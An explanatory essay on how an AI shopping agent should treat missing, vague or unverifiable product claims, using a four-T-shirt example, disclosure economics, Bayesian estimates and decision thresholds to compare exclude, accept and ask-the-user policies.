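# How a buying agent should handle missing and unverifiable product information

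## Missing product information and the three policies for handling it

A buying agent is software that chooses or buys products for a person, called the user. The user describes a product and the conditions it must meet, and the agent searches online stores, reads the listings, and recommends a product or pays for it. This works well enough when sellers publish the attributes the user cares about, but often they don't. (An attribute is any property of a product or offer that bears on the choice, such as fibre origin, total price or return terms.) A seller may omit where a material came from, make a claim that nobody outside the company can check, or offer something so new that no buyer has reviewed it. The agent can exclude such a product, accept it, or ask the user. Each choice implies a view of how much proof is enough, even if the agent's developer never wrote that view down.

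Suppose a user orders an organic cotton T-shirt, and the agent finds four in the right size and colour:

- Shirt A costs $30. The seller gives a certificate number, which the agent can look up.
- Shirt B costs $22. The seller writes "organic cotton" and gives nothing to check.
- Shirt C costs $18. The seller writes nothing about the cotton.
- Shirt D costs $24 and has a valid certificate, but no buyer has reviewed it. The other three shirts all have reviews.

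In a product table with an "organic" column, A and D have a "yes". B also has a "yes" if the software copies the seller's words into the table. C's cell is empty, and so is D's cell under "average rating".

### Four conditions that look alike in a product table

An attribute is missing when the seller says nothing about it anywhere the agent has read, as with shirt C. An attribute is indeterminate when what the seller says is too vague or contradictory to show whether the condition is met. If the seller of shirt C had written "made with organic cotton", the agent could not tell whether the shirt was all organic or 5% organic. An attribute is unobserved when the seller may have published it but the agent could not read it, perhaps because the store blocks automated visitors. A claim is unverifiable when it is definite but the agent cannot check it before purchase, as with shirt B.

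*Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether online stores publish enough for an agent to decide a purchase, uses a similar scheme. It rates each of the buyer's conditions as determinate, indeterminate or unknown. A condition is unknown if the software could not read the relevant information, and indeterminate if the software read the pages but they did not settle the question. The benchmark records an omission only after a prescribed search finds nothing. Terms can be easy for a computer to parse and still be indeterminate, as in "Returns within 30 days, exceptions apply". Contradictory terms are also indeterminate. One airline in the pilot promised on one page that customers could cancel within 24 hours without penalty, but on another page refused to refund part of the fare.

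Shirt B would probably be rated determinate under these rules, because the rating depends on the merchant's own statement and "organic cotton" is clear. The benchmark deals with proof separately, by grading what each piece of evidence could establish in a later dispute. Even a merchant's cryptographic signature on an offer provides what the benchmark calls "non-repudiation, not truth". The seller can no longer deny having made the claim, but the claim may still be false. A user who cares about the cotton mainly needs to know whether the claim is true, so unverifiable claims need a category of their own.

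Sorting these cases matters because each has a different sensible next step. If the store blocked the agent, the agent can't infer anything about the seller from the blank, but it might find the answer on the manufacturer's site. Asking the seller may clarify a vague phrase. Rereading shirt B's listing won't help, because only an outside source could support the claim.

An empty cell is also easy to misread as a "no". A filter that keeps only shirts marked organic drops shirt C, whose organic field is blank. If the filter instead removes shirts marked not organic, shirt C stays and wins on price. Both versions seem to match the user's request, and they differ only in how they treat a blank.

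A blank can have many ordinary causes. The seller's cotton may be conventional. The seller may buy from an organic farm that never paid for certification, or buy finished shirts from a wholesaler and not know whether the cotton is organic. The store's page template may lack a field for fibre origin. The agent may also have stopped reading too early. According to research by Wadi and Ma, summarised by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, agents skip attributes they need when those attributes take a lot of effort to read on a storefront and the user's goal is vague. A seller of conventional cotton has more reason to leave the information out than a seller of organic cotton, so the blank is some evidence against shirt C, though weaker evidence than a statement would be.

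An agent can reject an offer that clearly fails one of the buyer's conditions, even when other information is missing. At a resort in the same pilot, the nightly rate came with no information about tax, so the software could not tell whether the stay fitted the budget. But the resort stated its cancellation rule exactly, and the rule did not meet the buyer's condition, so the software could decline the offer without working out the total.

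### Why sourcing is the hard case

Economists sort product qualities by when, if ever, a buyer can check them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search qualities, which buyers can evaluate before purchase, from experience qualities, which they discover only by using the product. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence qualities, which remain expensive to judge even after purchase. The usual examples are whole products. Dulleck's *The Economics of Credence Goods*, for instance, lists clothes as search goods and wine as an experience good.

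The classes seem to fit attributes better than products, because the T-shirt has attributes in all three. Its colour is a search attribute. Whether it shrinks in the wash is an experience attribute. How a farmer grew the cotton is a credence attribute, and the user could wear the shirt for five years without finding out. Some attributes change class depending on how the user shops. A person in a shop can feel the fabric, but an agent reading a web page cannot, so feel becomes an experience attribute online, which the user learns about after delivery.

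Credence attributes are hard to handle because the usual buyer protections don't cover them. Reviews are a good guide to whether a shirt shrinks, but the people who reviewed shirt B know no more than the agent does about whether its cotton is organic, so even two thousand five-star ratings don't make the claim more likely to be true. A return policy helps a user whose shirt falls apart, but a user who received ordinary cotton can't tell and sees no reason to send it back. The agent's developers won't hear about these mistakes either, so if they tune the agent on complaints and returns, a policy of believing every "organic" label will look flawless.

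Certification avoids this problem by having someone who can inspect the supply chain do the check. The agent then looks up a certificate number before purchase instead of judging the cotton itself, but the user has to trust the certifier. Shirt D has the opposite gap from shirt B. Its certificate confirms the claim about its cotton, but nobody has yet reported whether its seams hold.

### What each policy does with the four shirts

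Under default-to-exclude, the agent treats an unproven attribute as absent. Under default-to-accept, it treats an unproven attribute as present or ignores it. Under ask-the-user, it asks the user about the unresolved case before buying. In the table, the agent buys the cheapest shirt left after it applies its policy, and Shirt A remains eligible under all three policies.

| Policy | Shirt B (claim only) | Shirt C (silence) | Shirt D (certificate, no reviews) | Purchase |
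|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default-to-exclude | Out | Out | In, unless the agent also requires reviews | D at $24, or A at $30 |
| Default-to-accept | In | In | In | C at $18 |
| Ask-the-user | Question to the user | Question to the user | Question only if reviews may matter | The user's choice |

Shirt D shows that a default-to-exclude policy needs to specify which attributes it covers. The user asked for organic cotton and never mentioned reviews. An agent that applies the policy only to the user's conditions buys D. An agent that adds its own review requirement rejects D and turns to its fallback, which is what it does instead of buying a doubtful product. The fallback is usually to buy a proven alternative or nothing. Here it is to buy shirt A, which costs the user $6 more than D.

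Asking the user also has limits. The user can't tell the agent how shirt B's cotton was grown, but can say how much the doubt matters, for instance whether saving $2 over the certified shirt D is worth it. Most people would presumably say no, but the $6 saving on shirt C is a closer call. The agent could ask the seller about the cotton instead, but a bare "yes, it's organic" would be another unverifiable claim.

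Each policy has an evidence standard, which is how much proof of an attribute the agent requires, and from whom, before it counts a product as having that attribute. For the same user request, the agent could buy any of the four shirts depending on the standard. An agent that needs no proof, and rejects only a stated "no", buys C for $18. One that accepts the seller's word buys B for $22. One that requires a certificate it can look up buys D for $24, and one that also requires other buyers' experience buys A for $30.

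The "from whom" part has to suit the attribute. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues list several kinds of record that could help in a dispute. An independent witness's capture of a page can show that the seller displayed certain terms at a certain time, and a payment processor's record can show the amount and the date, but neither shows how a farmer grew the cotton. How strict the standard should be depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with the fallback. A user with a skin allergy has reason to demand more proof about a dye than a user with a mild preference for organic fibre needs about the cotton.

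### What changes when an agent does the shopping

A shopper looking at shirts B and C can see what information is missing and decide whether it matters, using knowledge they would never include in an order, such as that the shirt is for painting a fence or is a present for a friend who campaigns against pesticides. An agent may make the same decision by a rule the user never sees. If it reports "organic cotton T-shirt, $22", the user can't tell whether it looked up a certificate or copied the seller's wording.

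Payment records don't supply the missing product information. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, produces signed records of what the user authorised and what was in the cart. But as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out, such protocols don't record the decision that led to the transaction, and a signed cart does not show that the goods matched the request. Responsibility for a mismatch is also unsettled. *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Courtney Robinson of the finance platform Akoya said at a June 2026 conference that companies were negotiating liability case by case, with no standard for purchases the user did not intend.

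Kahn's panellists also said that customers could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase, but that has changed quickly. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay without seeing the user's card details, initially for US subscribers to its Pro plan. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as a fingerprint scan, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. Similarly, the October system from Shopify, whose software runs many online stores, lets agents prepare a purchase but leaves checkout under the buyer's control, as described in EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents*. A person approves the purchase in both designs, but an item name, a total and a card would not show them that the agent had accepted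 the claim "organic" without verifying it.

Google and Amazon let the user settle more in advance. Google made the task mode of its Gemini assistant free in six countries on November 17. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) retells the company's own example, in which Gemini compared phone chargers, asked about wattage and colour, and checked out; users can set a hard spending cap beforehand. The questions filled gaps in the order, and the example involved no gap in a listing. Google concedes that the agent makes mistakes and sometimes hands the final click back to the user, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*. Amazon's Auto Buy feature goes further on a narrower task. It tracks an item's price and buys automatically when there is a sale, according to Godwin (2026) in *How to set up Amazon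 Alexa's price drop alerts and auto-buy feature*. The user has already picked the product, and a price on Amazon's own store is among the easiest attributes to observe.

Amazon blocks outside agents, while some other retailers let them in, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). When a store blocks an agent completely, every attribute on the store's pages becomes unobserved, however carefully the seller has filled them in.

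Agents also still miss questions they should ask. In autumn 2026, the card network Visa sent 22 agents shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask about it, for example whether the television had to work with games. The remaining 43% includes every kind of failure, so it doesn't show how often missing product information was the cause.

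For now, most shoppers seem to complete purchases themselves. LAist's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) cites a National Retail Federation finding that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend. Wahba reports that only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them. Constantin reported that OpenAI nonetheless expects users to hand over purchases entirely in time, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A $50 limit on clothing in December would allow all four T-shirts.

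## What a seller's silence or unsupported claim tells a buyer

The blank in shirt C's listing counts against it, but how much depends on which sellers tend to leave blanks. Around 1980, economists concluded that, under certain conditions, buyers should assume the worst of any seller who says nothing. Online stores rarely meet all of those conditions, but an agent that knows which ones are unmet, and roughly by how much, can estimate how much a blank should count against a product. It can also estimate how much weight to give a claim that nobody can check.

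### Why silence can mean the worst

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie. A seller with three apples could write "at least three" on the box and charge more for it, so a buyer who finds an unlabelled box can conclude that it is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but can't misreport it. Economists call this unravelling, because the sellers with the best products disclose first, then those with the next best, and so on.

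Suppose a product comes in five equally common grades, worth $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5 to buyers, and buyers pay whatever they expect a product to be worth.

1. If every seller is silent, buyers expect the average and pay $3. Sellers of grades 4 and 5 can get more by publishing their grade, so they publish.
2. Only grades 1 to 3 are now silent, so buyers pay $2 for a silent product. Grade 3 sellers publish.
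3. With grades 1 and 2 left, silence is worth $1.50. Grade 2 sellers publish.
4. Only grade 1 is silent. Buyers pay $1, and a grade 1 seller has nothing to gain by publishing.

Buyers can reason through these rounds without experiencing them. Grossman's buyers have never dealt with the seller before and work everything out from the seller's motives. If two grades sold at the same price, and buyers were right on average, the better grade would be selling for less than it was worth, so its seller would disclose the grade.

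The buyer's attitude, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", also applies to vague statements. Grossman's buyer reads "at least six apples" as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. A buyer who reasoned this way would assume that a product "made with organic cotton" contains as little organic cotton as the phrase allows.

The argument needs several things to be true:

- Sellers know the quality of what they sell, and buyers know that they know.
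- Publishing costs nothing.
- Buyers can check whatever a seller publishes, also at no cost, so lying doesn't pay.
- Buyers ask themselves why a seller would stay silent, and they agree on which products are better.

If all of this held for organic cotton, default-to-exclude would work perfectly, because every organic shirt would come with proof and the agent would never lose one by excluding shirts without it. Human buyers don't seem to be suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) found that players in a laboratory game were too trusting when the other side stayed silent. A developer can make an agent more suspicious, but has little control over whether sellers meet the conditions that apply to them.

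Grossman suggests warranties as a way around the checking problem for some attributes. A carmaker may be unable to prove that an engine is well built, but it can promise to pay if the engine breaks down, and buyers should be wary of a maker who won't promise. A warranty like this needs an event that both sides can observe. A shirt seller could offer a refund if the shirt shrinks, but this wouldn't work for a claim that the cotton is organic, because no such event would reveal that the cotton was ordinary.

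### Sellers who have nothing to publish, or can't afford to

Milgrom's model in effect lets buyers verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which real buyers usually can't do. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would cost the firm nothing to release. In Dye's model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding a forecast or doesn't have one.

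The same thing happens in the five-grade example if half the sellers have no data. Of 100 sellers, 50 have no data and must stay silent, and their products are worth $3 on average. The other 50 know their grade, with ten sellers in each grade. If the informed sellers of grades 1 and 2 hide theirs, 70 sellers are silent, and their products are worth $180 in total, or about $2.57 each. At that price, informed sellers of grade 2 prefer to hide and those of grade 3 prefer to publish, so the process stops there.

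Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give an equation that yields the same figure. With free publication, it amounts to

q × (m − p) = (1 − q) × S(p)

where q is the share of sellers without data, m is the average value of a product, and p is the price of a silent one. S(p) is the average amount by which informed sellers' products fall short of p, counting zero for any that don't. The left side is what buyers gain from silent sellers who are better than the price on average. The right side is what they lose to the ones who are hiding something. For q = 0.5 and m = 3, the two sides balance at p = 2.57.

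If only 10% of sellers lack data, the price of a silent seller's product falls to about $1.71, and only sellers with grade 1 products hide their grade. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) shows more generally that, for a given pattern of hiding, silence is worse news the more likely the seller is to be informed. An agent should therefore count missing information more heavily against a brand that runs its own spinning mill than against a reseller who buys finished shirts by the pallet. However, sellers can choose to stay ignorant. Jin and colleagues cite work by Matthews and Postlewaite on sellers who avoid testing their products so that nobody can later demand the results.

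Sellers can also stay quiet because disclosure costs money. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, studied markets where sellers know the quality of their goods but must pay to disclose it. Many of these costs, such as a yearly certification fee, are about the same for small and large firms, so a small firm pays more per item sold. If proof of grade costs $1,200 a year, a firm that sells 3,000 items pays 40 cents an item, and a firm that sells 1,000 pays $1.20.

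If buyers can tell large firms from small ones, every large firm above grade 1 publishes, because proof costs it only 40 cents. Among the small firms, grade 5 publishes first and then grade 4, which lowers the price buyers will pay a silent seller to $2. A grade 3 seller would keep only $1.80 after paying for proof, so grades 1 to 3 stay silent. Buyers will then pay $2 for a silent small firm's product and $1 for a silent large firm's, though both groups sell the same range of products.

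As the 40-cent case illustrates, disclosure costs lead to some withholding only if they are large enough. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that researchers in their own field often leave out this condition. Their model also often has more than one stable outcome, as does the small-firm example. If buyers start out paying only $1.50 for a silent product, grade 3 sellers do better to publish and keep $1.80. That leaves only grades 1 and 2 silent, which makes $1.50 the right price, so buyers' suspicion is partly self-fulfilling. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that markets will more plausibly settle on the outcome with the least disclosure.

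Misreading can instead push sellers to disclose. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, consider investors who interpret disclosures imperfectly. These investors may mistake a weak firm that publishes for a better one, but they would take its silence to mean it is one of the worst, so every firm may pay to publish. They suggest that this helps explain why many large companies buy environmental and social ratings that critics call expensive and unreliable. When nearly every seller in a category has a certificate, an agent shouldn't treat that as evidence that the certificate is accurate.

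Some blanks have still other causes:

- **Limited space.** Milgrom also modelled a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything omitted is no better than the weakest fact reported. An agent can absorb far more than a person, so lack of space is a poorer excuse for a seller who expects agents to read the page.
- **Differing tastes.** de Meza (1984), in *Private disclosure*, showed that sellers may reveal too little when buyers disagree about what counts as better. A seller might not mention that a shirt is heavy, since some buyers want heavy shirts and others don't. Organic cotton is less prone to this, because few people would pay extra to avoid it.
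- **Legal risk.** If a seller can be sued for hiding bad news, silence can be reassuring. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, found that this kind of risk crowds out positive announcements.

### Putting a number on silence

In 1976, Donald Rubin introduced a useful distinction between data missing at random and data missing not at random. Data are missing at random if, after accounting for what the analyst can see, the chance of a blank doesn't depend on the hidden value. Suppose one marketplace has no field for fibre origin, and an organic shirt is as likely to be sold there as an ordinary one. The agent can see which marketplace it is on, so the blank gives it no further information about whether the shirt is organic. Data are missing not at random if the hidden value still affects the chance of a blank, as when sellers of ordinary cotton leave the field empty because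 the cotton is ordinary.

An agent can't tell which case it faces from the product table alone, because the values that would settle the question are the missing ones. Someone has to trace the cotton in a sample of silent sellers' shirts. With an estimate from a sample like that, the agent can use Bayes' rule:

P(organic | silent) = P(silent | organic) × P(organic) ÷ P(silent)

Here P(organic | silent) is the chance that a shirt is organic given that its seller says nothing, and P(silent) is the share of all sellers who say nothing. Suppose 40 of 100 sellers offer organic shirts and 60 don't. If 30% of the organic sellers and 95% of the others say nothing, then 12 + 57 = 69 sellers are silent. Only 12 of those 69 offer organic shirts, so the chance that a silent seller's shirt is organic is about 17%.

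The answer changes a lot if organic sellers rarely bother to publish. The table shows both cases, along with three others.

| What the agent finds | Organic shirts that fit (of 40) | Other shirts that fit (of 60) | Chance of organic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, when 30% of organic sellers are silent | 12 | 57 | 17% |
| Silence, when 90% of organic sellers are silent | 36 | 57 | 39% |
| A store that blocks the agent from every listing | 40 | 60 | 40% |
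| An unverifiable claim that 70% of organic sellers and 35% of others make | 28 | 21 | 57% |
| An unverifiable claim that every seller makes | 40 | 60 | 40% |

How much an agent learns from a seller's silence depends on the ratio between the two silence rates. If 90% of organic sellers and 95% of other sellers are silent, the agent learns almost nothing. Most of its remaining doubt that a shirt is organic comes from organic shirts being in the minority to begin with. An agent that treats every blank as a "no" acts as if organic sellers were never silent.

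### What an unverifiable claim adds

In the table, Shirt B's "organic cotton" claim raises the chance that the shirt is organic only from 40% to 57%, even though sellers of organic shirts are twice as likely as other sellers to make the claim. How much the claim raises the chance depends on how many sellers of non-organic shirts also make it. If 5% of them did instead of 35%, the chance would rise to 90%. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), which studies markets for AI products of uncertain quality, uses the same calculation for quality signals that some poor products also carry.

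False claims also make silence less informative. When 35% of the 60 ordinary sellers falsely say "organic", only 39 stay silent. If 12 organic sellers are also silent, a product with no claim has a 24% chance of being organic, compared with 17% if no ordinary seller makes a false claim.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows when such a statement can still be informative. In its example, a company, Rayco, must give a worker, Sally, either a demanding job that suits people of high ability or another that suits people of low ability. If Sally would be happy only in the job that fits her, Rayco can ask about her ability and believe the answer. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she'll claim high ability and Rayco will learn nothing from her answer.

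A seller's advice about size can resemble the first case. The seller wants to make the sale but also avoid a return, so "runs small, order a size up" is somewhat credible. The claim "organic" resembles the second case, because the seller gains from being believed whether or not the claim is true, and the buyer won't find out later. In the pure theory, every seller would then make the claim, so it would carry no information, as in the last row of the table.

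In practice, some sellers avoid lying because they fear the law or their customers' reaction, or because they dislike it. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. The 57% figure depends entirely on this reluctance to lie.

A seller's comparison of two products can be more trustworthy than praise for one. *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a seller who earns the same from either of two goods and knows which one the buyer would value more. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and under the example's assumptions an honest answer raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. An agent could ask a shop which of its two shirts is cooler in summer, rather than whether a shirt is cool, if it has some confidence that the shop earns the same on both.

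Some sellers write "organic" without knowing whether it's true. A reseller, for example, may have copied the word from a wholesaler's spreadsheet. *Bayesian Bullshit* (2024) models speakers who may be uninformed and finds that, if the uninformed also want the listener to think well of the product, their claims reduce what informed speakers can convey. This hurts both buyers and the informed speakers, who in this case are the sellers who know where their cotton came from.

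### How sellers adapt to the agent's policy

The calculations so far assume that sellers' behaviour is fixed, which is reasonable for an agent with a few thousand users. But if a large share of shoppers use agents with the same rule, sellers will write their listings to suit it. In the context of AI buyers and prices, *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) argues that a test of the buyer's decisions also needs to model the incentives those decisions create. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) describes the equivalent problem for blank fields as "a missing data problem with a twist", because the decision rule affects which data go missing.

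Under default-to-accept, a seller who admits that a shirt is ordinary cotton loses the sale, while one who says nothing is still considered and can win on price. Organic sellers gain nothing from a certificate, so they stop paying for it. The share of them who say nothing might rise from 30% to 90%, which would raise the chance that a shirt whose seller says nothing is organic from 17% to 39%. The policy would then look better by the agent's own estimates, even though sellers were disclosing less.

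That improvement may not last. If organic cotton costs more to grow and agents won't pay more for it, some organic sellers will leave the market. *When Life Gives You AI* describes the resulting "death spiral", in which buyers expect less and offer less, so more good sellers leave. If organic shirts fell from 40 in every 100 to 10 in every 100, a shirt listed without a claim about its cotton would have about a 10% chance of being organic, even if 90% of organic sellers made no claim.

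If the agent excludes shirts whose listings leave out whether the cotton is organic, organic sellers have a reason to include it. As more of them do, a blank becomes stronger evidence that a shirt isn't organic, and the agent wrongly excludes fewer organic shirts. But if the agent accepts the claim without proof, sellers of ordinary cotton can also type "organic" to avoid exclusion, and once every seller has done so, the agent is back at 40%. Requiring a certificate number makes faking harder, but a seller could copy one from another company's page, so the agent has to check that the certificate covers this seller and this shirt.

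The classification paper proposes rules that give nobody a reason to hide data, including a modified form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method for sorting cases into two groups. By the same principle, filling in a blank truthfully should never lower a product's ranking with a buying agent. Default-to-exclude meets this standard because it treats a blank as badly as an admission of ordinary cotton. Ranking shirts by the Bayes estimates doesn't quite meet it, because a shirt with a blank scores 17% and a shirt whose seller admits to ordinary cotton scores zero.

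Much of the harm from demanding strict proof falls on honest sellers without certificates. Jovanovic concluded that markets already produce more disclosure than is socially optimal, and that governments should subsidise sales without disclosure. He warned that this result seems to depend on sellers being unable to misrepresent their products, and a seller can easily misuse the word "organic". Still, if an agent demands a certificate when the buyer has only a mild preference, a small shirt maker may end up spending more on proof than it is worth to buyers.

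Buyers could share that cost. *Paying to Know* (2026) argues that trustworthy information will still be scarce once agents make searching easy, and proposes that agents make small payments for it. In its example, an agent looking for a used car puts £20 towards an independent condition report, but only once the car is a serious candidate. Making sellers compensate buyers afterwards may work less well. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) found that higher damages for withholding information can make a seller disclose less often, presumably because buyers will pay more for an undocumented asset if they expect compensation when something was hidden.

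Under ask-the-user, sellers' incentives depend on how users tend to answer. If most users approve the cheap shirt despite the missing information, sellers face much the same incentives as under default-to-accept. The agent can also ask the seller. Grossman noted that when only a few specific facts matter, a buyer would simply ask for them, and an agent can easily ask every seller on its list. A seller who ignores a direct question about the cotton can't blame a page template with no field for it, so failing to reply is a worse sign than a blank on the page. It still isn't proof, since a reseller with no records may not reply either.

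## How each default policy sets a standard of proof

Whether the agent should buy shirt B depends on the 57% chance that it is organic, what the user gains if the claim is true, what they lose if it is false, and what the agent would buy instead. The last three set the acceptance threshold, which is the lowest probability at which buying the doubtful product is better than buying the fallback.

### Deriving the acceptance threshold

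Suppose shirt D has sold out, so the fallback is shirt A, which costs $30 and has a certificate. Shirt B costs $22. If B's cotton is organic, the user gets what they asked for and saves $8, which is the gain G. If the cotton is ordinary, the user is worse off than with shirt A by some amount L. L already subtracts the $8 saving, so if ordinary cotton makes a shirt worth $40 less to the user, L is $32.

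Let p be the probability that the cotton is organic. On average, buying B beats buying A when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

or, rearranged, when

p > L ÷ (G + L)

For the user with an L of $32, the threshold is 32 ÷ 40, or 80%. For a user who thinks ordinary cotton makes a shirt worth only $10 less, L is $2 and the threshold is 20%.

Among the 100 sellers in the earlier example, an unverifiable "organic" claim meant a 57% chance of organic cotton. Silence meant a 17% chance if most organic sellers publish and 39% if few do. None of these chances reaches 80%, so the first user should get shirt A. For the second user, the agent should buy the shirt with the unverifiable claim, and should buy a silent seller's $22 shirt at 39% but not at 17%. Shirt C costs only $18, and the $12 saving is more than organic cotton is worth to the second user, who would be better off with C even if it were certainly made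 of ordinary cotton.

The threshold also depends on the fallback. If shirt D comes back into stock at $24, shirt B costs only $2 less than a certified shirt, and the two thresholds rise to 95% and 80%. The agent should then reject B for both users, although nothing about B has changed.

A large enough loss pushes the threshold close to 100%. Suppose a dye gives the user a skin reaction so bad that L is $8,000. If the gain is $8, the threshold is 99.9%. A seller's statement that the shirt is free of the dye wouldn't be enough, even if such statements were true 99 times in 100.

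Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) works out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the basic formula as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with G and H with L gives the shopping formula. AI researchers use the same reasoning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a language model to answer only if it is more than t confident, then awarding one point for a correct answer and deducting t/(1−t) points for a mistake. If t is 80%, a mistake loses four points, the same four-to-one ratio as $32 to $8.

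Stating a threshold doesn't guarantee that a model will meet it. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow whatever target the user puts in the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. The questions came from maths, science and general-knowledge tests with known answers. Developers have much less feedback to train on for credence attributes.

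### What the two defaults assume

Default-to-exclude leads to the right purchase every time only if the threshold is above every belief the agent will encounter. With an $8 saving and beliefs of 17%, 39% and 57%, a wrong purchase must cost the user more than about $10.70. Default-to-accept is right every time only if the threshold is below all three beliefs, which requires a loss of less than about $1.70. Between those figures, both defaults lead to some wrong purchases. At a loss of $6, for example, the threshold is 43%, so the agent should accept the seller's claim but reject a product when the seller says nothing.

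The range depends on how honest sellers are. If only 5% of ordinary sellers falsely wrote "organic", a shirt with that claim would have a 90% chance of being organic cotton, and excluding shirt B would make sense only for a user who stood to lose about $75 on a $22 shirt. A developer who applied default-to-exclude to cotton would then in effect be assuming a loss that large. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* makes the general point that a threshold set directly by a designer or user implies an unstated view of costs and benefits.

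Even a neutral-looking standard has this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, a threshold of 50% gives the fewest expected errors overall. A developer who tunes an agent to minimize mistakes, weighting them equally, will therefore end up near 50%. For shirt B, that threshold suits only a user who would lose exactly $8.

### How exclusion compounds

Users often set several conditions. Suppose a user sets five, and every product in a category meets all of them, but sellers publish each attribute for only 80% of products, independently of the others. An agent that excludes any product with a missing value keeps 0.8⁵ of the products, or 33%. With ten conditions, it keeps 11%.

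Fewer products may be lost in practice, because sellers who fill in one field probably tend to fill in others. If the same fifth of sellers left every field blank, 80% of products would remain. The harm to the user also depends on how many suitable products there are. If only 33% remained, the agent would still have six or seven out of 20 suitable products to choose from. With two suitable products, there is a 45% chance that it would have none left, and the user would get nothing.

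The risk of wrongly accepting a product also grows with the number of conditions. A product with an 80% chance of meeting each of five independent conditions has only a 33% chance of meeting all five, but an agent that checked each condition separately against a 50% threshold would accept it. Lawyers call this the conjunction paradox. If a plaintiff proves two independent claims to a probability of 70% each, both meet the ordinary civil standard, but the chance that both are true is only 49%.

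One response in the legal literature is to judge the case as a whole, and an agent can do the same. If a single failure would spoil the product, the agent should estimate the chance that every condition holds and compare that with one threshold for the purchase. If each failure does separate damage, as with a tent that is slightly the wrong colour and has a small chance of leaking, the agent should add up the expected losses.

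### What a check is worth

The agent may be able to find out more before deciding, for instance by searching a certifier's register for shirt B's maker. The value of information is how much the expected result improves if the agent gets the answer first. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) recommend asking a question only when this value outweighs the burden of asking. Their software estimates the value for each question an agent might ask.

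For the user with an L of $32, the agent buys shirt A without a check. With a perfect check, it switches to B in the 57% of cases where the cotton is organic and saves $8 each time, so the check is worth $4.57 on average. For the user with an L of $2, the agent buys B without a check, so a perfect check helps only in the 43% of cases where the cotton is ordinary and is worth 86 cents on average. In general, a perfect check is worth the smaller of p × G and (1 − p) × L. The table gives the results for a $22 shirt, with shirt A as the fallback.

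| Chance that the cotton is organic | Purchase without a check, L = $2 | Value of a check, L = $2 | Purchase without a check, L = $32 | Value of a check, L = $32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | Shirt A | $1.39 | Shirt A | $1.39 |
| 39% | The $22 shirt | $1.23 | Shirt A | $3.10 |
| 57% | The $22 shirt | $0.86 | Shirt A | $4.57 |

If the check costs $1, the agent should skip it in only one of the six cases, the one where the shirt is probably organic and the user hardly minds if it isn't.

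When checking costs money, the single threshold splits into two. Pauker and Kassirer advise doctors to withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one, and test only in between. If a perfect check costs $1 and L is $32, the agent should exclude the product below 12.5%, check it between 12.5% and about 97%, and accept it above that. If L is $2, the upper threshold falls to 50%.

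Real checks are imperfect, and a check has no value if its result can't change what the agent buys. Suppose the agent asks shirt B's seller to confirm that the cotton is organic. Among sellers who claim organic cotton, 90% of those whose claim is true say yes, and so do 60% of those whose claim is false. A "yes" raises the chance that the cotton is organic from 57% to 67%, which is still below the first user's threshold of 80%. Any other reply lowers it to 25%, which is still above the second user's threshold of 20%. The agent would buy A for the first user and B for the second whatever the seller said, so it has no reason to ask.

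### What a question to the user is worth

The agent can also ask the user how much the cotton matters. Suppose the agent thinks L is equally likely to be $2 or $32. The average is $17, which gives a threshold of 68%, so without asking it would buy shirt A. If it asks and the answer is $2, it buys B and the user gains $3.71 on average. If the answer is $32, it buys A, as it would have without asking. Asking is therefore worth half of $3.71, or about $1.86.

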